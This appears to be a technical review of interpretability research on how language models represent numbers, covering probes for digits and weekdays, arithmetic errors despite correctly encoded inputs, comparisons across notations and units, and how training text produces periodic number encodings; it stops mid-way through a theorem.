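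The probes also failed on first items, such as Monday. This is hard to explain if the series form perfect circles, because Monday would then lie between Sunday and Tuesday and should be no harder to identify than Thursday. Feucht and colleagues found a related asymmetry in Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The model was almost always right when asked which month comes three months after June, but did poorly when asked the same about November, where the count goes from December to January. They conclude that such series still have a start and an end in the model.

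The first item in a series stands out in other studies too. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) examined the digits, the months and a set of size adjectives in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The digit 0 lay far from the digits 1 to 9 along the main direction, which Singh attributes to the many other uses of zero. Zero was also one of the four integers that the original sinusoidal probe decoded incorrectly in Llama 3 1B. A first item may have an irregular encoding because it occurs in text in ways that the rest of its series doesn't.

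Singh also found that the months followed a straight line least well, with a correlation of 0.41 between their order and their position, compared with 0.81 for the digits. This is compatible with the months lying on a circle, because the correlation for twelve evenly spaced points on a circle can be anything from 0 to 0.79, depending on the direction along which it is measured. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that the model encodes the order of the months poorly.

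The directions for digits, months and sizes were nearly at right angles to one another, so a probe for one series would probably not work on another. But Singh estimated each direction from about a dozen items, using vectors with 1,536 entries. Estimates from so little data are very noisy, and noisy directions tend to be nearly at right angles even if the true ones are not.

A model that arranges values in a circle may represent only those separate values, with nothing in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for each weekday and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the hidden state along this curve in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, as if it were switching between seven separate states.

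Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose hidden states would fall between those of two weekdays. An earlier study had reported that phrases for times of day shift a weekday towards its neighbour. They found shifts of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring weekdays were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In about 50,000 web page excerpts that ended in a weekday, the hidden states formed seven clusters with nothing between them.

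The probes of Štefánik and colleagues choose among whole numbers, so their accuracy shows that the points for 347 and 348 are in the right places. It can't show whether the model treats a point halfway between them as 347.5.

### Magnitude in models that read single digits

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) obtained a result that seems to conflict with a universal encoding. They studied four kinds of ordered information in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of code, the position of a cell in a table, and the magnitude of a number. For magnitude, they took 5,000 text samples from the web and labelled each number with its base-10 logarithm, rounded down, so all numbers from 100 to 999 had the label 2.

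They trained linear probes to predict the labels. They also averaged the hidden states for each label and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages. A count of one means the averages lie close to a line.

| Information | Best test score in the three models | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53% to 57% accuracy | 1 |
| Table column | 98% to 100% accuracy | 1 |
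| Indentation | 94% to 95% accuracy | 2 to 3 |
| Table row | 75% to 82% accuracy | 1 to 4 |
| Magnitude of a number | R² of 0.54 to 0.69 | 4 to 5 |

The magnitudes didn't appear in order along the main components. For the two Gemma models, Bassi and Tomar also searched for individual features that rise or fall steadily with magnitude, and found none among the top 20 at any layer they examined. They conclude that numeric magnitude has no clean geometric structure, although a linear probe can read it.

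The experiment could not have found the waves, because averaging removes them. From 100 to 999, a wave of period 10 completes exactly 90 cycles, so its average over these numbers is zero if each occurs equally often. The same is true of periods 2, 5 and 100. What remains in the average for label 2 can't be used to distinguish 347 from 348, which share that label.

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* reports that Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits, unlike the models that Štefánik and colleagues tested. When such a model processes the 3 in 347, it has no information about how many digits will follow, so it can't yet encode the number's magnitude.

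Even the evidence that a linear probe can read the magnitude is limited. In all three models, the probes reached an R² above 0.93 on their training data but scored far lower on test data. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B, the test R² was negative. Bassi and Tomar attribute this to overfitting. They trained the probe on 4,000 tokens, and this model's hidden states have 3,584 entries, so the probe had almost as many weights as examples.

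One of their findings does fit the failures on first items. Four features of Gemma 2 2B were among the strongest for more than one kind of information, and all four responded mainly to the value 0, as in no indentation or the first row of a table. Bassi and Tomar interpret them as marking the start of a structure.

### The range of models tested

Štefánik and colleagues established their result for three model families. All the models have single tokens for the integers up to 999, and none has more than about 30 billion parameters. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, OpenAI's recent open models have the same kind of number tokens, so researchers could repeat the comparison on them directly.

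The work also centres on English. Other languages may write the same quantity with different separators, number words or numerals. Models trained mostly on English might agree partly because their training texts are similar.

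## 2025 and 2026: wrong arithmetic from accurately encoded inputs

A model can keep 347 and 125 in near-exact form through most of its layers and still give their sum as 462 instead of 472. A wrong answer can come from an error in encoding the inputs, computing the result, or turning the result into output tokens.

Probes can help tell these failures apart. If a probe misreads an input, the encoding may be at fault. Kadlčík and colleagues write that the precision of the embeddings explains a large portion of errors in elementary arithmetic, but in most of the wrong answers, their probe read both inputs correctly. If probes read both inputs correctly but never find the right result, the computation probably failed. If a probe finds the right result in a hidden state but the model outputs something else, the error came later.

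### Correct results inside Llama 3.2 3B

Štefánik and colleagues used sinusoidal probes to read the results of arithmetic problems from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the probe gave the right result at any layer. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Operation | Correct answers | Wrong answers with the right result at some layer | The same, as a share of all problems |
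|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | no errors | no errors |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | 56.8% | 0.1% |
| Multiplication | 90.4% | 26.3% | 2.5% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.4% | 88.8% |

The subtraction figure is based on very few mistakes, about two in every thousand problems. In multiplication, the probes did not find the right result at any layer for almost three quarters of the wrong answers, which suggests that the computation usually failed. But the probes were less reliable for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction, so they may have missed some correct results. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the hidden states for products and quotients depart from the wave pattern that the probes look for.

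At least part of the gap in the division figures has a simpler explanation than a failure of the output step. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the model finds the right quotient internally in about 95% of problems but outputs it in 6%, which would be a very large failure.

### How often a probe would be right by luck

Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, and a correct reading at any one of them counts. If each reading has a probability p of being right by luck, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one correct reading is

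1 − (1 − p)²⁸.

For a random guess among 1,000 integers, p is 0.1%, which gives a share of only 2.8%. But p would only have to be 1.1% for multiplication, 3.0% for subtraction and 9.8% for division to produce the reported shares.

Some luck of this kind is likely, because Štefánik and colleagues found that the probes' readings gradually approach the correct answer from layer to layer. If a reading is equally likely to be any integer within five of the correct answer, it has one chance in eleven of being exactly right. A few readings this close could include a correct one by chance, even if the model never settled on the correct answer. The formula overstates this effect because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their readings are not independent.

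Division has the further problem that small answers are common. Among all exact divisions of numbers from 1 to 999, the answer is 1 in 14% of cases and at most 5 in 32%. If the larger number is divided by the smaller and the quotient is rounded down, the answer is 1 about half the time. A probe that favours small integers would often be right even if the model had not done the division. Spreading the answers evenly from 1 to 999 would not help, because every quotient above 499 requires dividing by 1.

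Štefánik and colleagues do not report the distribution of the answers or how often a fixed guess such as 1 would be right. Without that baseline, the 94.4% is weak evidence that the model computes quotients correctly and then loses them. A stricter test would use a separate set of problems to choose one layer, then count only the readings at that layer.

### Steering and removing layers

Štefánik and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by steering the model, adjusting a representation in small steps until it fitted the wave pattern of the correct result. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors.

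Steering is not a usable repair, because the researchers had to supply the correct answer. The earlier repair of four embeddings in Llama 3 1B needed only the input tokens, which are in the prompt.

Steering shows that the wave pattern of the result influences the output and that some answers are wrong because this pattern is missing or distorted. But at least 70% of the multiplication errors and 58% of the division errors remained even though the researchers had supplied the answer. For those problems, a pattern that the probe can decode correctly was not enough to make the model output the right token.

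In another experiment, Štefánik and colleagues removed whole layers, which is possible because each layer only adds to the residual stream. For each layer, they counted how often the probe could read the right result before the layer but not after it. They then removed the three layers with the highest counts, one at a time, for multiplication and again for division.

Accuracy improved in four of the six cases. In multiplication, only removing layer 4 helped, raising accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91% and reducing errors by about a quarter. In division, removing layer 5, 9 or 11 reduced errors by 27% to 64%.

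If the division figures start from the accuracy of 5.9%, removing a single layer raised it to somewhere between 31% and 66%. Recovered quotients seem unlikely to explain such a jump. All three layers are in the first half of the network, where the researchers note that the probes found a negligible number of correct results, so these layers had few correct results to destroy. Removing one may instead have changed the form of the model's answers or made small integers more likely. Removing other layers would show whether the choice of layer mattered.

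### Missing minus signs

Subtraction with a negative result is a clearer case of failure at the output step. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained models from four families. Most were accurate when the first number was larger and almost always wrong when it was smaller. Often the only mistake was a missing minus sign, as in answering 5 for 3 − 8.

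The table shows accuracy on problems with a negative result. The first three columns of figures are for the pretrained models, and the last is for versions trained further on instructions and worked answers.

| Model | Correct, no examples in the prompt | Correct apart from the sign, no examples | Correct apart from the sign, five examples | Correct after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
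| OLMo 2 13B | 3.7% | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13.7% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 33.5% | 87.7% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 24.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.4% | 36.9% | 96.4% | 100% |

The OLMo models nearly always computed the right magnitude. The other three did so reliably only when the prompt included five solved problems, and even then they rarely wrote the minus sign. With those examples, Gemma 2 9B got 95.6% of the magnitudes right but none of the complete answers.

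Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer to predict whether the result should be negative. The probes were right 100% of the time in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B and more than 99% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result is more convincing because the Gemma and Qwen tests used only 90 different pairs of single-digit numbers.

The sign of a − b depends only on which number is larger, so the probes may have detected a comparison of the inputs rather than a sign computed for the answer. Either way, the final hidden state contained the information needed to write the minus sign, and the model didn't use it.

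Instruction tuning largely solved the problem. Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that the models benefited from seeing such subtractions during tuning, and they found datasets with examples in OLMo 2's tuning data. But part of the improvement may come from having more room to work out the answer, since the tuned models could write up to 500 tokens and the pretrained models only 20.

### Correct digits behind wrong answers

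For most wrong sums, it is harder to tell whether the model computed the wrong answer or computed the right one but failed to output it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied additions such as 327 + 471 in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. This model writes one digit at a time, so they examined its hidden state at the equals sign, just before it writes the hundreds digit. They balanced the problems so that the model got this digit wrong in half of them.

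In the last layers, one set of probes predicted the digit the model was about to write and another predicted the correct digit, both with more than 90% accuracy. Half the model's outputs were wrong, so the probes for the correct digit must have been right on at least 80% of the problems the model got wrong.

A probe could find the correct sum by reading the two inputs and adding them itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5, where probes could already read the individual digits of the inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have found the correct sum there too, but probes found it reliably only in deeper layers.

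Sun and colleagues think, however, that the hidden state is more likely to contain partial, noisy information about the right answer than a clean copy of it, and that the probe learns to refine this information. If so, the model's computation is incomplete, and its output step also fails to make full use of the information the computation produces.

Probes trained on the same hidden states can detect when an answer is likely to be wrong. They were right more than 90% of the time on simple sums, and probes trained on those sums were still right more than 80% of the time on the steps of word problems. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without making any correct ones wrong.

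Similar gaps occur in other tasks. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes small models that do arithmetic but fail to check it, and reports near-perfect probe accuracy in the upper layers of three of them, including the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), Yuchi, Du and Eisner found that probes identify the larger of two numbers over 90% of the time, while the models' answers are right only 50% to 70% of the time.

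### Carries close to a threshold

In longer sums, a model can recognize every digit and still compute the wrong answer. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 4B on 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. The model reads and writes numbers as single digits, from left to right. Each digit of the answer depends on the carry from the columns to its right, whose digits the model hasn't written yet.

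Wen and colleagues define a carry potential Φ for each column. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 132 + 243 + 323, for example, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 8. For the hundreds column, Φ is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so the carry is 0 and the sum is 698. A small overestimate of Φ would change the carry to 1 and the answer to 798.

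They propose that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds the estimate down. Errors should then be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. The observed errors followed this pattern. The best fit (R² = 0.80) gave the noise a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the error rate would be about 34% at a Φ of 0.98, 2% at 0.9 and practically zero at 0.5.

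Probes on the final layer support the idea that the carry is the weak point. Wen and colleagues got 96.0% of the digits right when they combined a probe's reading of the column sum with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they combined the true column sum with a probe's reading of the carry.

Wen and colleagues conclude that language models often hold a correct carry potential, Φ, and fail only when they select a token. But their error model places the noise in the estimate of Φ, which suggests a slightly different explanation. If the estimate is already on the wrong side of a whole number, the mistake occurred in the computation, before the model selected a token.

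They also built a correction that can be applied without the right answer to the problem, although its probes were trained on correct answers to other problems. It checks whether the model's digit is consistent with the column sum and carry decoded by the probes, and replaces the digit if it isn't. This raised digit accuracy from 86.26% to 89.56%, removing about a quarter of the errors. A simpler method, which replaced the model's digit with the prediction of a probe trained on correct digits, reached 89.13%, so the carry theory contributed little to the improvement.

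### Elementary arithmetic in frontier models

All of these models have public weights and are small compared with the leading commercial systems. Outside researchers can measure how often GPT, Claude or Gemini gives a wrong answer, but they can't probe the hidden states to tell whether the error began with the encoding, the computation or the output.

Much of the evidence that models are poor at arithmetic is old. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that models quickly fail as numbers get longer, especially in multiplication, but it relies mainly on studies from 2023 and 2024. One of these found that models had more trouble with the last digit of a product than with the first. This is surprising because the last digit of 347 × 28 depends only on 7 × 8. The waves that encode last digits would provide all the information needed, so accurately encoded inputs are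 not enough for correct multiplication.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures reliability by the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. GPT-5.2 got 127 × 82 wrong, so its horizon for multiplication is below 127. This doesn't show how often the model fails, because a single mistake is enough to limit the horizon. Models with high average accuracy can still make mistakes on small numbers. The open Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were only 33 and 42.

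Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, all of which now have successors. The main test was Number Cookbook, which has 44 combinations of task and number format. Ni ran Gemini with both minimal and high "thinking", a setting that controls how much it reasons step by step before answering. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for numbers of ordinary length and for longer ones.

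| Model | Ordinary length | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Ni reports accuracy only as averages over the 44 combinations, which include fractions, scientific notation, digit counting and conversions between formats. A model could therefore add short integers perfectly and still score 77%.

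The method also has serious weaknesses. Ni gives no sample sizes and reached the models through an intermediary service, which makes the results hard to check. Some scores are implausible. Gemini with minimal thinking scored 26.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems, although Ni writes that frontier models score above 95% on the problems that set is based on. Claude scored 75.7% on the standard version but 85.5% on a version with an extra clause, which should be harder. Faulty prompts or a failure to extract the final answers could explain these scores.

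The comparison between Gemini's two settings is more informative because the model and the tasks stay the same. More reasoning raised accuracy on longer numbers by 21.6 percentage points but used about 21 times as many tokens per question. On these numbers, accuracy rose by 28.7 points for tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic, and by 9.3 points for tasks such as comparing numbers or converting formats. This fits the idea that written steps help mainly with computation, since the model can write down a carry instead of working it out within a single pass through its layers.

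But high thinking lowered accuracy on numbers of ordinary length, and it made almost no difference on the arithmetic part of another test, NumericBench (77.2% against 77.0%). Without sample sizes, we can't tell whether the smaller differences are real. Neither Ni's averages nor the zero-error horizon of GPT-5.2 gives a frontier model's error rate on plain addition, so the best measured figures for short sums still come from small open models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 100%.

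## February to June 2026: comparing numbers in different notations and units

The studies of wrong arithmetic used ordinary digits, but scientific texts mix notations, so 570 can also appear as 5.7 × 10². In a paper published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Yuchi and colleagues asked language models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger.

The models had no trouble when both numbers in a pair had the same notation, and compared them with 100% accuracy. Levy and Geva had found errors of 3% to 8% in Llama 3 8B on pairs that differ in a single digit, so such close pairs were probably rare in this test. With mixed notation, a model can no longer compare the two numbers digit by digit from the left. It has to put them on a common scale, for example a logarithmic one:

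log₂(5.7 × 10²) = log₂ 5.7 + 2 · log₂ 10 = 9.155

log₂ 580 = 9.180

### Three probes for a comparison

Yuchi and colleagues generated 11,200 pairs of numbers, 1,400 for each length from two to nine digits, and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. They trained the probes on 8,000 pairs, tested them on 1,600, and used the rest to choose settings.

They probed seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2, Qwen3, and two models that DeepSeek made by training a Llama and a Qwen model on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. They fitted three kinds of linear probe to each layer:

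- A magnitude probe estimates log₂ of a number from the hidden state at its last token. It is nearly the same as the probe that Zhu and colleagues used in 2024.
- A classifier predicts from the last token of the prompt whether the first number, a, is larger than the second, b.
- A ratio probe estimates log₂(a/b), also from the last token of the prompt.

In Mistral 7B, the magnitude probe had a median relative error of about 2.3% on the synthetic pairs, and its R² for both notations together was above 0.998. But 5.7 × 10² and 580 differ by only about 1.8%, which is less than the median error. The probe's estimates therefore can't be used to tell reliably which of the two is larger, which was the question Yuchi and colleagues started with.

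They also tested this directly by comparing the probe's estimates for the two numbers in each pair. Across the models, accuracy fell once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and it was at chance when they differed by less than about 15%. This is worse than a median error of 2.3% would suggest. With that median, if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the estimates would correctly order about 86% of pairs within 15% of each other. However, the median is for Mistral alone and does not reflect large errors in a minority of cases. An R² of exactly 0.998 would correspond to a typical error of about 27%.

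Probes fitted to one notation transferred poorly to the other. A probe fitted only to ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted only to scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. The probe trained on both notations found a direction that works for both. But many other directions work for only one notation, and training on that notation alone doesn't rule them out.

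On numbers from scientific papers, the median error rose to 19.06% and R² fell to 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers have many roles, which the model may represent in different parts of the vector. They attribute the low error on synthetic pairs to overfitting to one fixed prompt. The probe for papers also had only 4,000 training examples for about as many weights, so a shortage of data may explain some of its error.

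### Accurate probes and poor answers

To get the models' own answers, Yuchi and colleagues prompted them with one solved comparison followed by the question. They later fine-tuned the models on the 8,000 training pairs. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with the models' share of correct answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Correct answers, one example | Classifier | Correct answers after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with added probe loss |
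|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

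Before fine-tuning, the models answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier answered 93.5% to 98.9% correctly. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model that answers without step-by-step reasoning, answered 94.2% correctly.

Imprecise encodings are unlikely to explain the poor answers, because most of the questions don't require much precision. If both numbers in a pair have the same number of digits and are spread evenly, as the description of the data suggests, their first digits differ in eight pairs out of nine. Comparing only the first digits, and guessing when they match, would give the right answer 94.4% of the time.

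Given the size of the test, the classifier's scores for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 are no better than the first-digit rule's. Its 98.9% for Qwen3 is clearly better and requires information about later digits.

The classifier could also score well without the model having compared the numbers. If the hidden state contains both log a and log b, a linear classifier can subtract one from the other itself. Yuchi and colleagues infer that four of the seven models do compare the numbers internally, because in those models the classifier was much better on close pairs than either method based on estimated magnitudes. This is plausible, but the training objective could also account for some of the difference. The classifier is trained only to get the order right, while the ratio probe has to fit large ratios as well as small ones.

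### What one example tells a model

The classifier had trained on 8,000 labelled comparisons in exactly this format, while the models had only one example. A wrong answer may mean that the model didn't infer the task from the prompt.

Llama 2 and Mistral are the clearest cases. They almost always answered with the second number, regardless of its value. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama 2 switched too, always choosing the position that held the example's correct answer. (The printed prompt has the correct answer first, but the error analysis describes it as second, so the original order is unclear.) For these two models, a score near 50% reflects copying a position and is little evidence of how they represent the numbers.

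More examples helped every model, but going beyond about five added little. Alternating the position of the correct answer also removed the position bias in Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. The remaining errors were concentrated in pairs of close numbers. When the numbers were less than about 7% apart, the open models were still near chance, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version got 75% to 85% right.

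Examples also help with unfamiliar scripts. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that models were substantially less accurate when the same arithmetic problems used rarer numeral scripts or formats. A few solved examples, or an explicit list matching the unfamiliar numerals to familiar ones, greatly narrowed the gap. In both studies, the models could do more than they showed when given only the question.

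Even so, a model whose final layers encode the comparison should be able to answer a plain question about it. It may fail partly because it computes the magnitudes too late. For scientific notation, the best magnitude probes were near the top of the network. Attention in a given layer can only bring in what earlier layers have computed at other positions, so very few later layers can use a magnitude that first appears near the top.

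In support of this, Yuchi and colleagues report that across the seven models, the average accuracy of the probes in the first three layers correlated strongly with the share of correct answers, even though those early probes were poor. The accuracy of the best classifiers in the table has a weaker correlation with the models' answers, only about 0.45, and Llama 2 has one of the best classifiers but nearly the worst answers. With only seven models, neither correlation is strong evidence.

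### Fine-tuning the answer and the probe together

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of the models' answers from 57.3% to 91.6%. Once the models had been trained on the same pairs as the classifier, the gap between their accuracy and the classifier's shrank from 39 percentage points to about 5. Llama 3.1's answers after fine-tuning were more accurate than the classifier had been. Most of the original gap therefore comes from a lack of training on the task.

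Yuchi and colleagues then added the classifier's error to the training objective:

total loss = language modelling loss + 0.02 · classifier loss

The classifier was attached to a layer 90% of the way up the network, and training adjusted the model so that both the classifier's output and the written answer improved. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, which is 3.22 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, although the abstract describes the gain as an improvement over the base models.

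The DeepSeek Qwen model accounts for about half of the gain. Llama 2 hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 got slightly worse, by 0.6 points, or ten questions out of 1,600.

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. However, the added loss uses the same labels as the answers, so it gives the model a second training signal for the same task. That signal could improve the answers without changing how precisely the model represents magnitude. Adding the magnitude probe's error to the objective, which targets precision more directly, did not help. The researchers presume that magnitudes in the synthetic pairs were already accurate enough. They also acknowledge that they never changed the hidden states of a finished model to see whether its answers would change too.

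### Centimetres and metres

In June 2026, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, carried out such interventions on a closely related task. They asked models which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. A unit works much like the power of ten in scientific notation, since it multiplies the number by a fixed scale. If r is the number and s the size of its unit in metres, the correct answer depends on the sign of

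margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

with logarithms to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so the margin is −0.04 and the second length is larger.

The study covered five base models and two instruction-tuned ones from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The units were metric and imperial lengths and masses, and the numbers ran from 0.001 to 10,000. In every model, accuracy was high when the margin between the two quantities was large and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. The tokenizer is unlikely to be the cause of this pattern, because Qwen3 splits numbers mostly into single digits and Olmo 3 mainly into groups of three.

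This pattern alone doesn't show how the models compare quantities, because a model that converted both lengths to metres with some noise would also fail mainly on close pairs. Sasaki and colleagues therefore measured how much more probable one answer was than the other under each model, and tried to predict this difference with linear regressions on various cues. The results below are for Qwen3 4B and metric lengths. In the close pairs, the larger length is at most 1.58 times the smaller.

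| Cues | R², all pairs | R², close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Each length on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Number difference and unit difference, exact values | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Number difference and unit difference, signs only | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Number difference and unit difference, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |

On close pairs, two signs predict the model's choice far better than the margin does. The signs indicate only which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit. They are the same for 110 cm and 1.2 m as for 130 cm and 1.2 m, since the first side has the larger number and the second has the larger unit in both pairs. But 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm and shorter than 130 cm, so a model that relied on the two signs would favour the same side both times and get one pair wrong.

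The regression on the margin could fit poorly even if the model converted units exactly, because a straight line can't describe an abrupt switch from one answer to the other. Some of the close pairs also have the same unit on both sides, so the sign of the number difference gives the correct answer. But when the units differ, the larger number in a close pair always comes with the smaller unit, so the signs can't indicate which length is larger. An R² of 0.763 for the signs is therefore hard to reconcile with a model that converts units exactly.

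The account fits less well when metric and imperial lengths are mixed. On close pairs of these lengths, the two signs had an R² of −0.06, which is worse than always predicting the average. A metre is only 9% longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is larger helps little with such a pair. Cues in coarse steps reached an R² of 0.30, and a regression on all the heuristic cues, including the identity of each unit, reached 0.64.

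### Exchanging the number and the unit

Sasaki and colleagues tested whether the model uses these differences. They searched its hidden states for two separate groups of directions, one for the number difference and one for the unit difference. They then ran the model on one prompt and replaced the hidden states' values along each group with those from another prompt.

Suppose the number difference comes from "500 cm or 2 m" and the unit difference from "3 mm or 4 m". The number difference is log 250, or 2.40, and the unit difference is −3. Their sum is −0.60, so if the directions have the supposed meaning, the model should now choose the second quantity in the original prompt.

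In Qwen3 4B, the answer matched such predictions in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the layer and the random starting point, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, the first position where all four parts of the comparison are available. Sasaki and colleagues also looked for directions that represented each complete length on a common scale. Intervening on those directions worked better than chance but consistently worse than intervening on the two differences.

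These results are good evidence about the order of the computation. The model seems to compare number with number and unit with unit before combining the two comparisons, instead of first converting each length. The results are weaker evidence that the model uses heuristics, because the two exact differences sum to the margin, so a model that added them precisely would never make a mistake. The evidence that the model handles the differences coarsely comes from the regressions, and an accuracy of 88% to 96% is compatible with many failures on close pairs. Sasaki and colleagues note that neither method identifies a unique mechanism.

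A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the problem by converting the numbers to the same unit and notation before comparing them. In one of the paper's examples, a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm and correctly found it smaller than 46.431 mm.

### Approximate magnitudes and exact integers

For the number 580, a median error of 2.3% means being off by about 13, and an error of 19% means being off by about 110. By contrast, the sinusoidal probes of Kadlčík and colleagues and of Štefánik and colleagues recovered most integers below 1,000 exactly. Both the probes and the task contribute to this difference.

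Like the 2024 logarithm probe, the magnitude probe does not use any sinusoidal components that distinguish 580 from 581, so its error is only an upper limit on the imprecision of the encoding. It also covers eight orders of magnitude, while the sinusoidal probes were used to identify one of a thousand integers.

The model's layers also have to combine several tokens to get the value of 5.7 × 10², whereas 580 is a single token in Llama 3. The model may encode the 5, the 7 and the exponent exactly and still estimate the value of the whole number only roughly. The perfect scores on pairs in the same notation support this, because they suggest that the model reads each number accurately and loses precision when it relates one notation to another.

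A rough estimate on a logarithmic scale would fit the compressed number line that AlQuabeh and colleagues found. Sasaki and colleagues likewise decoded the margin from Qwen3 4B much more accurately as a difference of logarithms than as a difference in metres. An error of a few percent doesn't change the answer when one quantity is twice the other, but it can reverse the answer when they differ by 2%.

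Neither study looked for repeating waves in a model's representation of a number written in scientific notation. A model might represent 5.7 × 10² with the same waves as the token 570, including those that give the last digit. A sinusoidal probe trained on ordinary integers and tested on the same values in scientific notation would show whether the model represents the exact integer.

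## February to April 2026: how training on text produces the encoding

A tokenizer turns 347 into an arbitrary index, so the waves in its embedding must come from training. To study how this happens, Fu and colleagues, in a paper released in April 2026, trained models of about 300 million parameters from scratch on altered versions of the same text and checked which alterations damaged the encoding.

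Fu and colleagues distinguish between a Fourier spike at a period T and residues that a linear probe can read. They found spikes in every system they examined, but readable residues in only some. Earlier studies often took a spike as evidence that a model had learned the residues.

### Spikes in models and in word counts

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 that earlier studies had reported in transformers also appeared in newer transformers such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Language models with other designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, had them too, and so did the older word vectors GloVe and FastText.

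Fu and colleagues then counted how often each integer from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, without using a model. They applied a Fourier transform to the 1,000 counts and found the same spikes. A likely reason is that people round numbers, which makes 350 more common than 347 or 353. If every multiple of ten occurred twice as often as each of the other integers, and nothing else varied, the counts would repeat every ten integers, and their Fourier transform would have equally strong spikes at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2.

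An embedding that recorded only how common each number is would therefore have the spikes, but you couldn't reliably read the last digit from it. So spikes alone are weak evidence that a model has learned anything about numbers beyond their frequency.

### A strong spike with inseparable residues

Fu and colleagues prove that spikes and readable residues can come apart. For the embeddings **e**(0) to **e**(N − 1), they define the strength of the waves that repeat every T integers as

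**F**(ν) = (1/√N) Σ **e**(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

Φ_T = |**F**(1/T)|² + |**F**(2/T)|² + … + |**F**((T − 1)/T)|².

For T = 10, Φ_T adds up the waves with periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. Theorem 1 in the paper has two parts:

1. If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T better than chance.
2. For any T of at least 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier is right more often than 1/T + ε.

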